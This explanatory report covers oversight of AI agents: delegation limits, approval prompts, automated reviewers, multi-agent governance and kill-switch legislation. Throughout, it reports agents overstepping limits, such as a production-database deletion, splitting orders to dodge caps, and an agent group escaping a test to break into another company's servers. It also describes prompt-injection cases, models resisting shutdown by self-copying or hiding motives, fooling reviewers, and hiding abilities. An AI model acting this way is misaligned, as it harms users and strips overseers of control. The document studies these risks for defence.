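A delay is useful because nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. Railway (2026) announced the new 48-hour period on 1 May, citing the PocketOS deletion. But the delay covers only the operations its designers chose. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's support forum, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command inside a database had erased its contents. The volume itself still existed, and a reply explained that the safeguards from the PocketOS case did not apply.

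PocketOS had one safeguard, a written instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The agent could read this rule, but nothing enforced it. Such rules are common. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a model to check whether a built-in control could enforce each one. The model found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the rules, but human annotators confirmed only about a third of these matches, so the true share may be nearer 6 per cent. For example, no control matches "Never commit secrets" because the permission settings do not inspect a file's contents.

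### Passing on less authority

In a team, someone also has to decide what each agent may pass on. The insurer's claims manager may approve any payment. An orchestrator working on one claim needs only the right to read and pay that claim, and the agent that assesses the repair bill needs only the right to read it. If *A*₀ is the set of actions the manager may take, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sets that agents may take after one and two handoffs, then

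*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂

Each set contains the next, so a handoff can remove rights but never add them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this rule. It also recommends that permissions expire when the task ends and that there be a way to cancel them along the whole chain if something looks wrong. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds approval by several people and limits on how many times agents may pass a right on. If the insurer sets the number of further handoffs to zero, the payment agent cannot give its access to a helper.

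Common tools do little of this by default. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), today's standards for access tokens can record who delegated to whom but don't reduce the rights at each step. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks confined a sub-agent to its task unless the developer added the controls.

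Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company VotalAI sells a product for this purpose, also simulated 2,000 delegations in an invented system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions when it inherited its parent's token, but only 1.5 on average when software narrowed the token at each handoff. This gap follows from the set-up, because the parent's token allowed every action. The more useful result is that each check took less than three millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave the checks out. The hard part in practice is working out which rights a subtask needs, and the simulation gave the software that information.

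### The confused deputy

An agent with few permissions can still do harm by getting a more privileged agent to act for it. Security researchers call the second agent a confused deputy. In the process Reid and colleagues describe, an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate.

In the claims team, a customer's letter might contain a hidden instruction to pay $14,000 at once. The intake agent cannot make payments, so it asks the payment agent, which checks its own permission to make payments and sends the money. It should have checked whether whoever started the request was entitled to trigger this payment.

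*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) uses that test to separate misuse from ordinary delegation. A bank's customer has no access to its systems, but a payment service may move money for the customer because the customer is entitled to cause that payment. The software in front of the payment agent can apply the test only if it has a trustworthy record of where a request began. In July, the agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems had no such record and took a peer's "GO" as permission.

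*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends making this check each time an agent uses a tool, because a valid login at the start of a task does not cover everything that follows. The paper reviews 89 sources and identifies how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems. The stock agent that split its orders into $9,999 lots exploited this gap.

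### What approval prompts catch

Even with narrow rights, an agent can take some actions that a person would want to see first. Coding agents handle these with approval prompts. The harness pauses, shows the user the proposed command, and runs it only if the user accepts.

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently examine some requests more closely than others.

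Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users.

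In two smaller experiments, people did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

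| Experiment | Share of bad requests | Bad requests that people stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 13.6 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | About 60 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 in 12 | 45.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log of earlier steps | 6 in 12 | 67.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, log with consequences linked | 6 in 12 | 75.8 |

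The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people caught a far larger share of bad requests when such requests were common. Bad requests are rare in real work, so Anthropic's result is probably the closest to what a company should expect from its own staff.

Hossain and colleagues also show why an attentive reviewer can fail. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The approval prompt shows the right recipient and an ordinary file name, so the reviewer can't tell from it that the agent copied the raw invoices several steps earlier.

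Most of the improvement in their experiment came from showing reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, helped slightly more, though that gain could be chance. Reviewers took longer with the fuller displays: the median decision took 39 seconds with the log and 33 with the linked version, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. They also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests.

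### Users who stop approving

Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

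Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching and step in when needed, although an interruption would have come too late to prevent the PocketOS deletion. Another possible explanation for the higher rate is that an agent running without approval prompts gives people more to interrupt.

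Standing rules could reduce prompts while keeping some control. Yan let one group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person. But this group stopped only about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request, 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action.

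Only a "never" rule protects against a hasty approval. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had approved 133 by hand.

### A second model as the reviewer

Automated review replaces most approval prompts with a second model that allows or blocks each risky action. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, and when it tries to act outside it, a separate agent evaluates what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do.

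*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) traces 10,000 Codex actions in an illustration from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to review all 720 requests.

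Claude Code's auto mode allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing files in the current project. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, reviews the rest in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

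| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed (%) | Harmless actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent exceeding its request | 9.7 | |
| | Invented cases of hidden instructions | 0.7 | |
| | Real requests to leave the sandbox | | At most 0.9 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its request | 17 | |
| | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7 | |
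| | 10,000 real actions | | 0.4 |
| | Commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11 | |

The companies used different cases, so the table cannot show which reviewer is better. The 17 per cent miss rate is the most realistic, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of those cases but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid constant interruptions.

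Wrong blocks by auto mode matter less than false alarms do for human staff. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At its error rates for real actions, auto mode would stop about 8 of them and wrongly block 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be right. In most of the wrong cases, the agent would try another way, and no person would need to respond.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as destructive but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" as permission to overwrite shared work. Better detection of dangerous commands would not fix these errors.

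Auto mode might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's examples of what it should block include an agent that meets a login error and starts searching for other tokens. Auto mode doesn't review file reads, so the agent might still have found the token, but the classifier would have reviewed its command to Railway. Nobody has reported testing auto mode on that case.

Outside tests have been encouraging but focus on attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work, and the share that auto mode missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made changes. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Much of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without auto mode.

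Automated review did less well in Yan's experiment. The automated reviewer stopped about 54 per cent of unwanted actions, slightly fewer than people did when they approved each action themselves. The experiment used everyday tasks such as email and shopping, where it may be harder to tell what a user wants than in coding.

### Reviewing a team's handoffs

A reviewer can lose track of the user's wishes when one agent delegates to another. To the sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction looks like a request from the user, so anything the orchestrator asks for seems authorised. Claude Code therefore runs its classifier when the orchestrator hands out work, while the instruction can still be compared with the user's own words. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. The first check can block the handoff, but the second only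 adds a warning because the sub-agent has already acted.

A developer can give a sub-agent its own permission mode, but if the parent agent runs in auto mode, the parent's mode overrides it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). By November, auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so a team that relies on a stricter sub-agent should check which mode it actually runs in.

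Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead it, and it does not cover anything that happens inside the sandbox. It also judges requests one at a time, so a model that hides its intentions can send one that looks harmless. OpenAI's hindsight test on the July attack did not establish how well automated review works when hundreds of agents work together.

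### Reading 70,000 messages

In July, the agents' main message board accumulated more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At one a minute, a person would need about 1,170 hours to read them. Keeping pace would have taken about 29 people reading eight hours a day, and more at busy times. On the first night, 1,188 messages arrived in three hours, almost seven a minute.

Even those readers might have missed the attack. Each would have seen only a small part of the conversation, and a message containing a login means little to someone who hasn't read why another agent wants it. If a model read everything first and passed on 1 per cent, people would have 700 messages to read, which would take about 12 hours. They would also depend on the model to choose the right ones.

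Another way to cut the load is to ask people only about actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API. At that rate, a team whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would send 80 to a person, who could review them in under three hours at two minutes each. This works only if software can identify which actions are irreversible. At Railway in April, a deletion could be undone if it was made through the website, but the same deletion took effect immediately through the API.

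### Do people lose the skill to supervise?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires, which is a deeper problem than a heavy workload. People stay good at judging work by doing it. When an agent does the work, they get less practice and follow events less closely, yet they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

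They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user who accepts any fluent summary teaches the model to write fluent summaries. The agent can then fool the human reviewer in the way a model fools a grader in reward hacking.

The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but they may recover after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mainly from older research on automation, users' own reports and studies of other uses of AI, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts are risky, but people may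 have taken them before they had agents.

Their proposed remedies are mostly cheap enough to try without waiting for better evidence. Reviewers could:

- write down their own judgement before they see the agent's
- review related actions together instead of one by one
- take breaks and rotate between jobs
- regularly do the underlying work without AI

Companies could also test reviewers with planted errors and assign approvals only to reviewers who don't gain from them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results against the reviewers.

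Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools will not be enough, because a clearer display cannot help someone who is exhausted or no longer understands the work. The results of Hossain and colleagues fit this argument, since volunteers with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in sessions of only about 20 minutes.

### Ten agents or thousands

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) thinks that people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants large swarms outlawed. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources, Davenport mainly argues that nobody can govern what they cannot monitor. The July incident supports this argument, because the agents together did something OpenAI had not foreseen from any one of them, and they acted far too fast for staff to follow.

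The number ten is a guess, however, and Davenport cites no experiment for it. A ban on swarms would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which a single agent carried out while the company's founder watched. It might also have missed the July group, which OpenAI had started as separate runs, unless it counted every agent that could reach the same shared system. A ban would also prevent some useful work. Davenport notes that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, although OpenAI could not rule out that they had drawn on a researcher's private data.

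People who favour automated safeguards draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will run thousands of agents. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argues that people's ability to check code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to write it, or people will lose reliable control. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51 per cent in a year while reviewers' capacity stayed flat, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026). The company's automated reviewer accepted 331,000 changes, which caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of changes that people had reviewed. People probably reviewed the riskier changes, however, which would make the automated reviewer look better than it is.

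The best evidence for this side is Anthropic's test on identical commands, in which auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Anthropic sells the product, but the gap is too large to dismiss on that ground. For routine commands, a company that replaces approval prompts with a good automated reviewer will probably be safer, especially if its staff have already started to turn the prompts off. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it tuned its code-reviewing model to raise fewer false alarms, even though the model then missed more faults, because people bypass a safeguard that gets in their way.

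The argument is weaker for rare actions with serious consequences, because a reviewer that misses 17 per cent of overreaching actions could let one of these through. Anthropic still advises people to check important changes to live systems themselves. A person who sees three such requests a day, with the history behind each, is much more likely to judge them well than one who sees 300.

Someone also has to take over when the automation fails. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal that agents should handle computer outages first and call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein expects this to work most of the time, but in a hard case the agents may try several repairs that make things worse before calling anyone. The engineer then has to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, possibly while they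 are still changing it. A company that plans to rely on engineers as a backup should let them freeze every agent before they begin work, and have them handle enough ordinary outages to stay in practice.

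## Agents with different owners: the Australian framework and the law

An engineer can freeze every agent only if one company runs them all. When Hugging Face found intruders on its servers in July, it could shut them out but could not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government deals with this loss of control. It was the first publication of Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

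The framework sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, such as a contract or an online marketplace's terms. In an open environment, nobody governs the whole system.

The tier depends on whom an agent deals with, so a company can move into a riskier tier without changing its own agent. For example, a company may build a service agent for human customers and not notice when customers start sending their own agents.

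### One purchasing agent in three tiers

Suppose a café chain has an agent that buys its supplies. The property director tells it in confidence to stop ordering for a café that will close in March. A colleague's staffing agent then asks why deliveries to that café are ending, and the purchasing agent replies that the café is closing.

Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. Developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so a model that serves several people does not reliably keep track of who may know what. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. Those tests are more than two years old. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), agents leaked nothing when they had a correct list of who could see what.

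The café chain can apply every remedy itself. It can keep a separate context for each person the agent serves, or not tell the agent why the orders are ending. It can also have the agent write a placeholder wherever a confidential detail belongs, and let ordinary software fill in the detail only if the recipient is allowed to see it. If something still goes wrong, the chain can stop both agents and read both logs, although the colleague will still know about the closure.

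Next, the purchasing agent orders coffee on a platform where it deals with suppliers' agents. In an example from the framework, both sides use the same form, which lists the item as coffee, the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The buyer's agent is ordering 18 bags for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates for 3 July. Every field is filled in and valid, so a structured handoff does not catch the mistake.

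The café chain can require a person to approve large orders, but it cannot control how the supplier's agent interprets "18". The companies' shared agreement can define units and date formats and name someone to settle disputes. The platform can make both agents restate the terms before a deal becomes binding, and hold each deal for a cooling-off period. Restating the terms helps only if the agents write out their interpretation, such as "18 crates on 3 July", instead of repeating the ambiguous fields.

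The chain can still stop its own agent, but not the supplier's. The platform could suspend the supplier's agent from trading, but the agent would keep running on the supplier's computers and could trade elsewhere.

Finally, the purchasing agent looks for cheaper coffee on the open internet and finds a seller nobody at the chain knows. A public reputation service shows 95 good reviews and 5 bad ones, but the seller's agent wrote all 95 good reviews under different names. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. If the service counted each verified owner only once, the seller would have one good review and five bad ones, and its score would fall from 95 per cent to 17 per cent.

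This remedy requires someone to link every agent to an accountable person, and no widely trusted body does so. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. The investigation could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. This does not prove manipulation, because one person may have good reasons to run many agents. But the number of agents is a poor measure of how many independent opinions they represent.

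If the chain wants to deal with unknown agents, it has two options. It can limit what its own agent may do, for instance by letting it collect offers from unknown sellers but not pay them. Or it can keep a more capable agent and join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call this second approach polycentric governance because several independent bodies share the work. Most of these schemes are still immature, so the limited agent is the safer choice for now. In either case, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary.

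The table shows what the café chain can still do in each tier.

| Fail-safe | Colleague's agent | Supplier's agent on a platform | Unknown agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every agent involved | Yes | Only its own; the platform can suspend the other | Only its own |
| Read the full record | Yes | Only its own half, unless the platform joins the logs | Only its own half |
| Find out who is responsible | From its own access records | Through the platform's identity system | Only if the owner has adopted a shared standard |
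| Test the agents together | Yes | If the supplier takes part | Only against imitations |
| Undo a transaction | Usually | During a cooling-off period or through a dispute process | Rarely |

The chain can no longer stop every agent once it deals with another company, even on a well-run platform. It can compensate by arranging its own side so that a misbehaving partner can do little harm. For example, if the harness holds back payment until the coffee arrives, the chain can protect its money without having to stop the seller's agent.

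The July incident shows that singular governance is not enough by itself. OpenAI had authority over every agent involved, but it did not know that they had formed a group, and it took days to find and stop them all. The incident also does not fit the framework well, because Reid and colleagues describe "substrate escape" as someone outside leading an agent away from the environment its owner controls, and in July the agents found their own way out. The framework's main remedy, allowing an agent to connect only to approved services, would not have been enough, because the agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had approved.

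### Attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation

The framework traces four governance practices across its tiers. One is attribution, which means establishing which agent caused an outcome and who answers for it. Within one company, this mostly depends on good records, although some failures result from many reasonable steps rather than a single decisive one. When agents belong to different companies, each company holds only part of the record. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its part of a shared log, which commits the company to its account but does not prove the account true. On the open internet, an agent with a poor track record can return under a new name.

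Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts within the authority someone has given it. In one of the framework's examples, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If the seller had been another department, a manager could have cancelled the order. Here the seller may already have acted on it, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before closing the deal would have prevented the problem.

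The most extreme authorisation failure in the framework is rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. Its owner may believe the agent has been stopped while copies keep running elsewhere, and on the open internet nobody has the authority to shut them all down. A company can cap an agent's spending and the number of copies it may start, or use a less capable model, but Reid and colleagues place rogue replication at the limit of what companies that deploy agents can address.

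Oversight is harder when agents belong to different companies, because a company that watches its own agent closely can still miss a pattern involving many agents. For example, if several sellers' agents each learn that competitors match price cuts and follow price rises, prices climb without the agents exchanging messages. Assad and colleagues found something similar among German petrol stations using pricing algorithms that were not language models. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after the stations adopted the algorithms.

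The sellers profit from such a rise, so they have little reason to look for it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to require monitoring and to watch for matching price changes itself. It could suspend the agents involved, although matching changes can have innocent causes, such as a rise in the cost of coffee beans.

Evaluation means testing whether agents are fit for their task. The café chain cannot put a supplier's agent in its own sandbox, so it needs either a joint test or an imitation of the supplier's agent, which may behave differently from the real one. A stranger's agent may also have a reason to hide an ability. In that case no practical number of tests can show that the agent lacks the ability, although a single test can show that it has it. Results also go out of date as other companies change their agents.

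### Experiments with more than one owner

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The customer's agent does not know at first which businesses can meet a request or what they charge, and the business's agent does not know the customer's budget, so they have to find out by talking. Agents can search, send and fetch messages, make formal offers, and pay, all through a central server, so the market resembles a platform under federated governance.

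The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only under ideal search conditions. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer.

The café chain would struggle to notice this failure, because the agent would buy acceptable coffee at an acceptable price from whichever supplier answered fastest, and nothing in its log would look wrong. The harness could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them in random order, but an agent that always picked the first of five would still choose the best offer only one time in five. A better fix would be to have ordinary code rank the offers by price and delivery date, and leave the agent to judge what the code cannot.

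Bansal and colleagues ran the agents on both sides themselves, using invented restaurants and contractors. Real companies would adjust their agents over months to exploit the other side's weaknesses, which could make the results worse. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less biased toward the first offer.

Reid and colleagues cite other experiments in which agents have conflicting interests. Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared resource, such as a fishery, that would recover if they did not take too much. With neutral instructions, the agents usually used it up quickly. Kraidia and colleagues added one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents, and the group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable agents got significantly better deals in negotiations. A company that saves money by using a weaker purchasing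 agent could therefore lose those savings through worse deals.

### How much of the framework is judgement

Reid and colleagues built the framework by reviewing research and consulting ten people on industry practice. They ran no experiments. They list controls that could in principle address each failure and leave companies to choose among them. They make no policy recommendations.

Experiments support the Australian framework's account of the failures better than its choice of remedies. The evidence is strongest for singular governance, and comes from the Berkeley study and tests of how readily agents conform to one another. Even there, the framework sometimes goes beyond the evidence. For example, it ranks structured handoffs very highly, but Chen and colleagues found that a form may do little unless something checks it.

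In federated governance, most of the failures were observed in simulations, and many of the controls come from human institutions. Cooling-off periods protect consumers, stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing too far, and fishing communities have long enforced quotas. These are sensible starting points, but agents can act much faster than the people these rules were made for. Trials on a real platform would show which controls still work with agents.

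The chapter on open environments is the most speculative. Some of the dangers it describes already exist. On Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. Other dangers, such as agents taking control of the registries and reputation services they depend on, are grounded in theory, but Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed them at scale.

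The framework is useful mainly because it identifies who can act on each risk. If a company learns that only the platform can fix a problem, it can demand the fix before joining or decide not to join.

### Watching a whole population

Several of the framework's ideas about large numbers of agents come from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They warn that specialised agents could together acquire a dangerous ability that none has alone. Testing each agent against a danger threshold would miss this.

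They propose mapping which agents influence which others and looking for places where capability is concentrated. In July, such a map might have revealed the agent that became the group's orchestrator, since it was sending hundreds of assignments. But someone has to see the traffic between agents to draw the map. OpenAI could have seen it in its own systems, and a marketplace can see it among its members, but nobody can see enough of it on the open internet.

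A second proposal is a population-wide circuit breaker that would automatically slow or pause agents when their combined activity crossed a threshold. Reid and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret so that agents could not stay just below them.

Suppose a thousand purchasing agents buy from whichever of two coffee roasters is cheaper. One roaster cuts its price by a few cents and receives a thousand orders at once. It raises its price to cope, and all the agents switch to the other roaster, which then raises its price too. Each agent is working as intended, yet neither roaster can plan its production. A circuit breaker could pause the switching.

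Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. This would give people time to intervene, but it might not calm the market. If every agent waits an hour and then acts on an hour-old price, they will still move together, and the swings could grow. Delays of different lengths would spread out the orders. A simulation like the one at Microsoft could compare uniform and varied delays.

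Some of the hardest open problems in the framework concern stopping and identifying agents across many platforms:

- No standards body has brought platform operators together to agree on a joint halt, and an operator that stopped everyone's agents might be liable for the interruption.
- No trusted organisation issues identities to agents in the way that Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, issues security certificates to websites.
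- There is no reliable way to tell everyone that an agent's credentials are no longer valid. Short expiry dates help, but they suit long-running agents badly.
- Reputation services must resist fake identities, and also the tendency of language models to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise reviews.

Other problems arise even when a company uses only its own agents. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system will do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues suggest having agents submit their plans for approval, or giving them more freedom as they build a record of good work. Companies also have few failures to learn from, because public databases mainly contain incidents that made the news.

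### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, which is close to what engineers mean by a fail-safe.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national assessment bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended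 for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers update agents often, so how many stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

The Act classifies systems by their intended use, so the café chain's purchasing agent would probably not be high-risk, although an agent that screened the chain's job applicants would be. Even for the screening agent, Article 14 concerns oversight of that system and doesn't require a stop button that also stops another company's agent. The new regulation mentions "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to assess.

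The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's July test would probably have been exempt from Article 14 even if the rules had been in force. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, which may cover more of what happened.

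The Act covers providers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An unknown seller's agent could therefore fall under the Act, but a regulator would first have to find out who made it.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the postponement does not affect the transparency duties for AI systems that interact directly with people. Those duties help a person who is talking to an agent, but they don't help a company find out that its customer is an agent.

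### The American kill switch bill

In the United States, the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that this was days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the text Lieu published is dated 13 July, so the drafting began before the public knew of the attack.

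The bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off particular users, and shut the model down altogether. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. For a company at the $500 million threshold, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from the model. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of that revenue.

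The definition of an incident includes interference with a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, and pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. These count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it was exempt. A regulator could reply that the exemption ended when the agents broke into another company's servers. The bill leaves this question open, but its sponsors could settle it by stating that an agent that leaves the test environment is no longer in a test.

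The bill is also unclear about models that a company does not release, such as the one most of the July agents ran on. OpenAI would probably qualify because of its public models, and the shutdown duty could then extend to its internal ones, but the wording is open to dispute.

| | EU AI Act, oversight rules | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
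| Interacting agents | No specific rule in Article 14 | No specific rule, but stopping a model affects every agent that depends on it |
| Internal testing | Mostly exempt before release | Incidents during structured testing do not count |
| Shutdown | A person must be able to halt the system safely | The company must be able to stop the model, and the government can order it to after an incident |

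The bill has no specific provisions on agents that interact, but it could restore some of the power that companies lose when they deal with outsiders. The café chain cannot stop an unknown seller's agent, but the company that runs the underlying model can, because the agent depends on that company's servers for every step. Shutting down the model would also stop every other customer's agents, so it would usually make more sense to suspend the seller's account, which the bill also provides for. Neither measure works on a model that the seller has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

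Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that capable models could resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. It reports that developers have already caught models trying all three. This is a reason to put the switch where agents cannot reach it and to test it regularly. The bill requires companies to have a switch but not to practise using it. In July, OpenAI could already shut down its own models, but it overlooked one version for days.

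TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports a different concern among businesses, about what happens to companies that rely on a model when the government orders it to stop. An abrupt halt could leave payments half finished. Under the bill, the department must first consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version would help if that version does not have the same fault.

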